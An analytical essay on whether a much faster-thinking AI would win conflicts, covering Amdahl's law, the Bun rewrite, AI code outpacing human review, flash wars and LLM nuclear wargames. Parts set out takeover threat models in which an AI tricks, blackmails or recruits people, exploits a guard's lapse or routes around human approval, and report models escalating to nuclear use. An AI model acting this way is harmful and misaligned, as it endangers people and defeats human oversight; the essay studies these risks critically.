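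Each further turn multiplies the work by ten. In general, if the opponent has *b* plausible moves at each turn, a speed-up of *S* lets the planner look this much further ahead in the same clock time:

*extra turns = log S ÷ log b*

If there are ten possible moves at each turn, a planner that thinks a thousand times faster can look three turns further ahead, and one that thinks a million times faster can look six turns further. Good planners can extend this by ignoring unpromising moves, but foresight still grows much more slowly than speed. Looking further ahead also doesn't help with a move the planner never considered.

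The machine could also pay close attention to many people at once. A mind at 10,000 times human speed could hold 1,000 telephone conversations and have ten seconds to think about each caller for every second that passed. It could look up what the caller had written online, notice a hesitation and consider several replies. If one person wasn't persuaded, it could hang up and call someone else.

A thousand human callers could make the same calls, but one fast mind could also quickly finish work that can't be split among people. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that the group may have the advantage of its members' different knowledge and approaches.

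Speed would also let an attacker choose when to act. If a guard looks away for two seconds, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed has the equivalent of 33 minutes to notice, check whether it is a trap and decide what to do. A human burglar has to guess in advance when the guard is likely to look away.

Perhaps the most useful benefit of speed is never having to decide in haste. A two-second pause in a conversation gives a mind 10,000 times faster than a human's more than five hours to consider its reply. Boyd's method of piling problems on an enemy commander until he breaks down would probably fail against a mind that had months to deal with each problem before the next arrived. But the extra time may add little when a decision is easy or depends on a fact nobody has yet discovered.

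### Why a few actions might be enough

Faster thinking doesn't make ships sail faster or cells grow faster, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that a civilisation thinking 1,000 times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology 1,000 times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for the results of experiments.

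People who expect a much faster mind to win think a clever reasoner can often shorten the slow steps. It might find that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test. It might run many unreliable tests at once and combine the results. If ten theories remained, it might build a device that works whichever one is true.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Einstein's general theory of relativity. By their count, astronomers took eight years to test it on new data, which they did by measuring how the sun bent starlight during the 1919 eclipse. But the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not, so careful physicists had good reason to believe it before the eclipse.

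Their other historical example, the Human Genome Project, is less impressive than it sounds. Researchers expected it to take fifteen years and finished two years early, a saving of 13%. Better methods and equipment let them map most of the genome in the final two years, but they had to develop those methods first.

The fast side in a conflict may not need many slow steps. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that an AI with internet access could do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do. It could pay people, trick them, blackmail them or ask for their help, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot prone to flattering its users, many of them demanded it back, although the model hadn't tried to recruit anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple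 of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

If they are right, a long loop time may not protect the slower side. The machine could spend centuries of subjective time choosing one action, and its opponents might not realise there was a contest until the action took effect. They wouldn't experience the confusion and paralysis Boyd described, because they wouldn't be trying to respond.

The argument is weakest in how much it requires those few actions to achieve. A crime boss in prison relies on an organisation that he usually built while he was free. The laboratory plan needs a design that works after very little testing, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't show that thinking alone can produce one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has suggested making such claims more definite by choosing a particular technology, specifying the number and speed of the AI workers and the machines they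 control, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. Such an estimate for the laboratory plan would be much better evidence than the three days in Yudkowsky's story.

### How fast AI systems work in 2026

The strongest AI systems write roughly forty times as fast as a quick typist and ten times as fast as an adult reads, which suggests they are far from 1,000 times human speed. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52, both on their most thorough settings. That is about 40 words a second, while a quick typist types about one and an adult reads about four.

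Models of this kind write out much of their reasoning before they answer, so output speed also limits how fast they can think. But output speed doesn't measure the speed-up factor, because nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a given amount of human thought. A model that writes forty words while an engineer writes one may need far more words to reach the same conclusion.

These speeds are almost the same as the 50 tokens a second calculated for the much older A100. Newer chips are faster, but developers can use the improvement to run larger models instead of faster ones. Smaller models can be faster. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*, GPT-5.6 Terra writes 104 tokens a second, twice as many as Claude Opus 5, but scores lower on the company's intelligence index. The top of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists entirely different models as the leaders in intelligence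 and in speed.

AI can still do long tasks much faster than people could. Bun is a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The original had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days, and he thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

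Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in the story. But there is some outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the released Claude Code program, which suggests the translated Bun already runs on a very large number of computers.

Doing a year's work in 11 days is a 33-fold reduction in clock time, but most of that reduction probably came from parallel work. Sumner ran about 50 workflows in that time. In a typical workflow, one copy of Claude wrote or corrected code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at the same time, and at their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

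Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the project used 690 million output tokens. One copy of the AI, writing 50 tokens a second without a break, would have taken about 160 days, or 3,800 hours, to produce them. Three engineers working for a year put in perhaps 5,400 hours, so a single copy may have been only about 1.4 times as fast as an engineer, hour for hour. The comparison is rough because it relies on Sumner's estimate and an assumed writing speed, and because the copies spent many of their tokens checking one another's work.

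A faster model would have shortened only part of the job. In Gergely's account, the copies took about two days to write the new code and half a day to get it to compile, but about five days to get Bun's tests to run and pass. Some of those tests take more than a minute. One slow search command froze the computer's disk for minutes at a time, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner also spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, and for most of the 11 days he read the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

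The task also suited parallel work unusually well, because the copies could translate separate files at the same time. They could also find errors in the new code by running Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million individual checks. An enemy doesn't provide such tests, and may try to hide which attacks have worked.

Still, present systems fit the argument from numbers better than the argument from serial speed. An essay on the blog Cold Takes makes the argument from numbers without assuming that any AI is cleverer than a human. Its thought experiment involves a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Halving each one's speed would do little good if they could double their numbers by renting more computers, so a defender would also have to limit how many computers they could use.

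## The case that thinking is rarely the slow part

In 2008, the year Yudkowsky published his story about the aliens, the technology writer Kevin Kelly replied to a very similar scenario in *Thinkism*. In that scenario, an AI learns to design proteins within hours and has laboratories send it the parts of a tiny machine two days later. Kelly imagined such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

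Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything ever published about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, and they can't go faster than a cell's metabolism. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He accepted that a computer can simulate a cell very quickly, but said people would still have to check the simulation against experiments on real cells, which would be just as slow.

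Kelly was writing about scientific discovery, and a conflict may not need new discoveries. A general can win a battle with the trucks he already has, and a hacker can use a flaw that somebody else found. Kelly's argument is strongest against plans that depend on an untested technology, such as the one involving a biology laboratory. For other conflicts, the sceptics need to show that thinking takes only a small part of the loop time.

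### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a law about the limits of adding more processors to a computer. The same arithmetic applies to a faster mind. Suppose a loop takes a time *T*, and a share *p* of it is thinking. Thinking then takes *pT*, and everything else takes *(1 − p)T*. If thinking becomes *k* times faster and nothing else changes, the new loop time is:

*new time = (1 − p)T + pT/k*

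Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole loop:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)*

As *k* grows, *p/k* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed *1 ÷ (1 − p)*.

Jim Storr describes a division that needs 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, though his point was that real divisions react faster than this. Thinking takes a third of the 36 hours. A planner 1,000 times faster would finish in 43 seconds, cutting the total to 24 hours and 43 seconds. That is a speed-up of just under 1.5 times, and 1.5 would be the limit even if planning took no time.

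Compare a mathematician who spends 999 hours finding a proof and one hour typing it up:

| Thinking becomes faster by | The division's operation speeds up by | The proof speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.20 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 1.43 times | 9.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.499 times | 500 times |
| 1,000,000 times | just under 1.5 times | 999 times |

A planner ten times faster than a human staff gives the division most of the benefit it could get from faster planning. The division would also save 12 hours if its troops carried out the plan in half the time, with no change in planning speed. For the mathematician, thinking faster speeds up the whole job by almost the same factor until the hour of typing becomes the bottleneck.

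A 1.5-fold speed advantage can still matter in a war. A division with that advantage could complete three operations while its enemy completed two, which Boyd would have considered serious. But the difference is much smaller than the one in Critch's video, where people appear frozen.

### Steps that a fast mind has to wait for

Sandberg describes the physical world as sluggish from the point of view of a fast controller. A command has to reach the motor that will carry it out, the machine has to move, and a signal has to come back. In clock time, his estimate of the delay amounts to:

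*delay = 2L/v + KL*

Here *L* is the size of the machine, *v* is the speed of the signal, and *K* is how sluggish the machine is per metre of size. The speed of the controlling mind doesn't appear in the formula. If a robot arm a metre long takes half a second to respond, that delay is the same for any mind controlling it, and a mind running at a million times human speed waits almost six subjective days. Small machines close to the mind respond sooner, so fast thinking is more useful for controlling them than for controlling a tank or a ship.

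Transport and construction take much longer. A cargo ship travelling at 20 knots takes about six and a half days to sail from New York to Southampton. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took seven and a half years from the laying of its keel in 2009 to its delivery in 2017. TSMC started building its first chip factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, so an AI that needed chips from a new factory might have to wait years.

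Sometimes a decision has to wait for information that doesn't exist yet. In January 2020 the American company Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. In the main trial, about 30,000 volunteers received two injections of vaccine or placebo, four weeks apart. The researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the virus to show whether the vaccine worked. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days, though regulators could have shortened the delay by accepting weaker evidence.

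A fast system can also act before it has enough information, at the risk of being wrong. In October 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War of forty years earlier, and oil prices jumped. Sandberg argues that a trader who stops to check whether the news is real is too slow, and that once prices start moving, acting only on the truth is no longer profitable.

Organisations add delays of their own. Sandberg points out that the slowest participant in any interaction sets its speed. If a contract needs six signatures and one signatory is on holiday until Monday, it makes little difference whether the other five took a minute or a day.

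The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applies this idea to whole economies in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on a paper he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. He distinguishes four stages: inventing a method, building products, early adoption of those products, and people adapting their work to them. Factories, for example, got their largest gains from electric motors only after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems.

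Kapoor and Narayanan don't think this protects anyone from attack. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal gang doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. They think defence depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand and repair the damage. They still count on slow steps to hinder biological attacks, because an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment and needs practical skill that is hard to learn from a text.

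With that concession, much of the argument no longer applies to conflict. An attacker may not face the delays that hold back an office or a hospital, and those delays may also slow the target's defences.

### When faster is fast enough

Sandberg writes about time compression, the shrinking of the time a computation takes, and thinks it can be very valuable when other things haven't sped up equally. Cutting the calculation of tomorrow's weather from years to hours, for example, turns a useless forecast into a valuable one. But once the forecast arrives in time for people to use it, getting it a second sooner is worth very little.

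He calls one kind of jump a "cybernetic feedback shift". It happens when a controller, meaning anything that monitors a quantity and corrects it, becomes fast enough to keep up with what it controls. For example, a helmsman who reacts too late keeps turning the boat after it is back on course, so it swings from side to side, while a quicker helmsman holds it straight.

A standard equation for a controller with a delay shows where the jump comes:

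*dx/dt = −g · x(t − τ)*

Here *x* is how far the boat is off course, *g* is how strongly the helmsman corrects, and τ is the age of his information. The outcome depends on *g* multiplied by τ. If this product is above about 1.57, each swing is larger than the last. Between about 0.37 and 1.57 the swings die away, and below 0.37 the boat returns to its course without swinging.

If *g* is 0.5 per second, a delay of four seconds makes the boat uncontrollable, while a delay of half a second is short enough for a smooth return. Cutting the delay to half a millisecond wouldn't make the boat any steadier. A faster helmsman could correct more strongly, but only up to the rudder's limits.

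Cars have similar thresholds. An airbag's control unit has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to fire. According to Sandberg, electronics could already do this in the early 1970s, and faster computing since then has mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Planning a route takes a human driver minutes, so 1990s computers were fast enough to help.

When there is a deadline, saving a little time can also be decisive, which Amdahl's law doesn't show. Sandberg gives the example of an empire that loses a province if its army arrives after the rebels have dug in. Suppose the rebels need 60 days to dig in. The news takes 20 days to reach the capital, the emperor deliberates for 10, and the army marches for 35, so it arrives too late, on day 65. An emperor who decided instantly would speed up the response by a factor of only 1.18, but his army would arrive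 on day 55 and he would keep the province. Deciding instantly would make no difference if the march took 20 days, because the army would arrive in time anyway, or if it took 50, because the army would still be late.

The opponent can also move the threshold. If the rebels learn to dig in within 40 days, the emperor is too late again. When the first to act takes the whole prize, as in some kinds of financial trading, any lead over a rival helps, however fast both sides already are.

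### What happened when code became cheap

Writing software should suit a fast machine because the work is mostly thinking and nothing heavy has to move. Two large studies from 2026 measured how much faster the work became.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, which he chose to measure in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

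Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. This left a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose for themselves when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

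Reviewing didn't keep up with writing code. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. After adjusting for size, changes written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author. Amdahl's law would predict this kind of queue.

The company mostly dealt with the queue by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, since developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, but that measure would miss many slower kinds of damage.

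The second study is much broader. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before the tools were so common. They then estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from simple autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised:

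| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times (up 180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times (up 30%) |

The increase shrinks at every stage between writing a line of code and releasing a finished version. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces had broadly risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps during their first three months had not.

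Their explanation is that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work, as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. In a simple version of such a model, with equal weight on AI output *A* and human effort *H*, finished output is:

*output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

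If *A* and *H* both start at 1, output also starts at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and making *A* infinite raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any positive weight on *H* limits how far *A* can raise output, as in Amdahl's law.

Counting releases may understate what the developers gained, because a team can put more improvements into each one. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. More importantly for a conflict, an attacker doesn't need customers or tidy code. The attacker may only need a program that breaks into one computer once, and if so, the work skips the stages where the productivity gains disappeared.

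### Ways round the slow steps

Amdahl's law assumes that planning finishes before action begins. But a division can send its fuel trucks forward while the staff are still choosing the route. This overlap helps slow planners most. If eight of the division's twelve planning hours overlap with useful movement, the operation takes 28 hours, and an instant planner would save only four hours.

A fast planner gains more when something goes wrong. Suppose the division finds a bridge destroyed six hours into the operation. If its staff need another 12 hours to make a new plan, the division either waits or follows orders that no longer make sense. A planner 1,000 times faster has a new plan in under a minute, and the division loses only the time it takes to turn round. A campaign with many such surprises requires much more thinking time than the original 12 hours.

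The law also assumes that the slow steps take the same time as before. Suppose the fast planner spends an hour on the plan, which is about six weeks of subjective time, and finds a way to carry out the operation in 12 hours instead of 24. The total falls from 36 hours to 13, a speed-up of almost 2.8, compared with the supposed limit of 1.5. That limit holds only if there is no faster way to carry out the operation, which may be the case.

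Good simulations could also replace some slow steps in science. When Kelly republished his essay, a reader replied that biologists and economists already experiment on detailed computer models, and that an experiment on a model is a kind of thinking. Protein folding, which the AI in Kelly's scenario solves in a few hours, supports both Kelly and the reader. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy, without a new experiment for each one. But it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century.

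Simulation is harder where nobody has gathered the data. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* argues that biology has no basic laws from which a computer could work out how a body will respond to a treatment, because the relevant processes range from molecules to whole organisms and from femtoseconds to decades. As a possible answer, *Lab vs. Life* mentions that a very capable AI may develop general skills that let it improve in a new field with little feedback. Such an AI would need fewer experiments, but probably still some.

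Machines and better methods can also speed up the slow steps. Early in the Second World War, American shipyards took about 230 days to build a Liberty ship, a standard type of cargo ship. The average eventually fell to 42 days, largely because workers built big sections separately and then welded them together. If Storr's division could plan 1,000 times faster and carry out its plans five times faster, its operation would take 4 hours 49 minutes, a speed-up of about 7.5 times, and almost all of that time would still go to execution. The shipyards needed time to reach their new pace, though, and an AI would have to get someone to build automated factories before it could use them.

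*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow start doesn't prove that AI will keep spreading like earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of any forecast based on electric motors. If AI systems begin to review, build and test as well as plan, the human share of the loop could shrink suddenly, and past delays would be a poor guide to later ones.

Human approval is probably the easiest slow step to remove, because nobody has to build anything. Sandberg expects fast systems to deal mostly with each other and limit their contact with people, much as engineers try to avoid using the slow parts of a computer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found signs of this in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than a change's author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight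 percentage points lower for changes with such traces. Among "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

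## The case that speed harms the side that relies on it

Human reviewers slow a process down, but they also catch mistakes. A software company that skips review may release a bug and fix it the following week, but an army that does so may fire a missile at the wrong ship, which it can't undo. Some scholars of military AI therefore argue that relying on machine speed endangers a force, even if its machines are as fast as their makers claim.

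First reports from a battle are often wrong, and a commander who acts on them in the first minute can't use a correction that arrives in the tenth. Speed also multiplies errors of orientation. A tired lookout who mistakes a fishing boat for a warship makes one error, but if a program makes the same mistake, every ship running it may repeat the error before anyone has looked into the first case.

James Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that AI can't reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation, and that armies' growing dependence on it will make human involvement more important. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reach a similar conclusion from economics in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that AI makes prediction easier, meaning filling in missing information from data. A program might put the chance that a truck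 is carrying ammunition at 90%, but someone still has to decide whether 90% is enough to justify bombing it in a crowded street. As prediction gets easier, good data and judgment become more valuable, which gives an enemy more reason to attack them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect wars fought with AI to be full of confusion and friction rather than quick and decisive.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, calls the worst case a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Suppose two rivals patrol the same strait with armed drones. One side's drone flies closer for a better look. The other side's software classifies this as an attack run and jams the drone. The first side's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires. Each program followed its instructions, but neither country had seen the other's instructions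 because both keep them secret. No one has the authority to halt both armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

An exchange escalates when each response is stronger than the last, and its speed determines how long anyone has to stop it. If every response is 20% stronger than the one before, the tenth is about six times as strong as the original provocation (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Governments that respond once a day would take ten days to reach that point, with time to talk between responses, while machines that respond every second would take ten seconds. If each response were 20% weaker instead, the same machines would de-escalate just as quickly, so the outcome depends heavily on the rules people give them.

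Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how fast conventional weapons could lead to nuclear war even if people kept control of the nuclear ones. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war very quickly may doubt that they will have time to make decisions once it starts. They might plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning, before enemy missiles land, or let local commanders launch without asking the capital. Time pressure also pushes people towards snap judgments. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's related warning that a country fighting at machine speed may lose faster as well as win faster.

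### Predict, then act

White (2026), of the U.S. Army War College, thinks armed forces are already replacing the OODA loop with something shorter. At first, software merges observing and orienting into recognition. The F-35 fighter, for example, combines data from its radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor. Later, software forecasts what the enemy might do, such as where they will dig in several days from now, and a person decides how to respond. Finally, the system acts without a person making the decision. It predicts a single outcome, gives it a confidence score, and acts if the score passes a threshold that someone set beforehand.

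White calls this last version "predict-act". Boyd wanted to act faster than the enemy could respond, whereas a predict-act force tries to predict the enemy's move and prevent it, without necessarily understanding why he would make it. White worries that an enemy could feed it fake signals and provoke a pre-emptive strike that suits him. A system trained on past wars might also miss a move nobody had tried before.

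White's examples of predict-act weapons already in service are less alarming. They include the Phalanx gun, which shoots at missiles approaching a ship, and drones in Ukraine that steer themselves through the last part of an attack when the enemy jams their signals. These weapons predict where a moving object will be moments later, which is largely a matter of physics. Forecasting what an admiral will decide tomorrow is much harder, and White gives no example of a weapon that fires on such a forecast.

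He would keep the speed but limit what the machines can do with it. Commanders would set a confidence threshold near certainty for machines to act in an unclear crisis, and a lower one for fast defensive fighting. Specialists would try to fool their own side's systems, and staffs would sometimes have to reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan by hand. A reader commented on the essay that a confidence score already reflects choices people made about training data months or years earlier. In Boyd's terms, much of the machine's orientation is set before the war, and raising the threshold won't correct it.

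### What a few minutes can be worth

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The early-warning system reported one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the system was new. Ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

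Some invented numbers show why a second source matters so much. Suppose that on any day of a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. The satellites always detect a real attack, but they also raise a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. Then:

*chance that an alarm is real = 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%*

Ten out of eleven alarms are false, even though the system rarely makes a mistake. If a radar with the same error rate but different causes of error also shows missiles, the chance of a real attack rises to 99%. Petrov made some progress by considering the number of missiles, but he needed new information to know whether the attack was real.

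Geography limits how long anyone can wait for it. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington. For Islamabad and Delhi, which are about 700 kilometres apart, the usual estimate is about five. (The textbook formula for a projectile on its most economical path, √(2 × distance ÷ gravity), gives a little over six minutes, and a flatter path is quicker.)

Suppose officers need four minutes to detect and check a launch. That would leave leaders in Washington 26 minutes and leaders in Delhi one. If software did this in ten seconds, leaders in Delhi would have nearly five minutes. Horowitz suggests AI might make nuclear war less likely, partly because faster sensing can leave people more time to deliberate. He also thinks armed forces have strong motives to keep control of their most destructive weapons, though he considers the evidence too thin to settle the matter.

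### Crises in simulation

Nobody has fought a war between two heavily automated armies, so researchers have turned to wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes one run by the American research organisation RAND, set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed many autonomous systems. China left many decisions to AI but still had people aboard its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan mostly left decisions to people but relied more on unmanned craft.

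An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan recounts the game's moves. China followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an unmanned cargo ship sank. When China also shot down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft, the allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The Americans said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

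RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. The players' moves suggest other causes too. The Americans couldn't interpret an odd order, and China may have thought that destroying unmanned craft carried little risk. Slower machines could have led to the same problems. According to RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), it is still unclear how unmanned weapons affect leaders' readiness to use force.

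This was also one exploratory game with imaginary weapons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial in 2023. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies.

Other researchers have let language models make the decisions. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, eight copies of a model each ran a country through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 kinds of action. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the models still chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones. The 2025 study repeated the game with two simple changes and got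 much less escalation, so at least part of the escalation came from how people had set the models up.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident. Payne scored escalation on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline.

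Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think during each one, so this isn't clear evidence that time pressure makes machines reckless. A player who is losing on the last turn has little left to lose, however long it deliberates. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. He is also inconsistent about the worst outcomes. In the main text he attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to random accidents, but in some footnotes he describes them as the model's own choice.

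*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, in many variants, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model, and most of these answers were threats. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a leader who asked twice might well get different advice. The scenarios have no agreed right answers, and each was a single multiple-choice question with no opponent to respond. Like Payne's games, they test a model's judgment much more than the effects of its speed.

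### Whether human review is a handicap

One objection to these warnings is that a cautious side may lose. A missile skimming the sea may come over a ship's horizon less than 30 kilometres away. At three times the speed of sound, it arrives in under half a minute, and a crew that stops to discuss it may die before agreeing on a response. In the RAND game, the Americans and Japanese took a less escalatory approach, which gave China the initiative and let it largely decide when the fighting got worse.

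The reply gets stronger when both sides reason this way. Two governments might each prefer a world in which everyone keeps human review. But each can gain an advantage by dropping it while the other keeps it, and may not dare to keep it once the other has dropped it. Both then drop it and run a greater risk of a flash war. A government can accept everything Scharre argues and still conclude that being the slower side is too dangerous.

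This reasoning treats review as one decision for a whole army, when a government can decide separately for each kind of action. As a rough rule, a reviewer is worth having if:

*e × c × H > L*

Here *e* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, *H* is the harm from the mistake, and *L* is the average loss from the delay. For a ship's anti-missile gun, *L* can include the loss of the ship, which is a strong reason to let the gun fire by itself. For nuclear retaliation, *H* may be millions of deaths, while *L* is small if the country has submarines that can strike back after an attack.

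Horowitz accordingly expects countries confident that they can strike back to take fewer risks with AI. He thinks more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea, may find automation more tempting. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

A reviewer who approves everything reduces *c* to zero but still causes a delay. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitoring a system did worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than others did without one. Those with the aid missed events it hadn't flagged, and followed its advice even when completely reliable indicators contradicted it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that time pressure and high stakes make people rely on such advice even more. Petrov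 distrusted his system partly because it was new. A successor who had watched a better system get everything right for ten years might have reported the false alarm as an attack.

### An adversary that thinks faster and better

Most of these objections concern machines that act quickly and judge badly. An adversary that thought a thousand times faster than people, and at least as well, could fit three and a half days of thought into a five-minute warning. It could question its first impression, look for signs of deception and work out how its opponent would interpret each response. The objection that speed means hasty judgment mostly doesn't apply to it.

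But the fast mind might still have to wait for the ground radar, and could spend its three and a half days thinking about one ambiguous satellite report. Longer deliberation also doesn't guarantee restraint. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the recorded discussions of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis, and never chose to make a concession. In one game Gemini recognised that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, predicted another empty threat anyway, and lost to a nuclear attack. A mind with better judgment might avoid that mistake, but speed alone wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

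The danger of a flash war also depends on how fast the other side is. A much faster machine facing only people could pause between moves while they caught up. Two equally fast machines could leave each other little time to deliberate, as human commanders do now. They could also negotiate as quickly as they fight, if each had some reason to believe the other.

Relying on a faster and wiser adversary to blunder is a poor defence. It may blunder less often than the people facing it, and one of its mistakes could start a war that kills them.

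## Did German tempo paralyse the French command in 1940?

Boyd told his students that the Germans beat France in 1940 because they moved too fast for the French to keep up. He relied heavily on German memoirs, but both armies also left orders and reports marked with the time, so historians can check the claim almost hour by hour.

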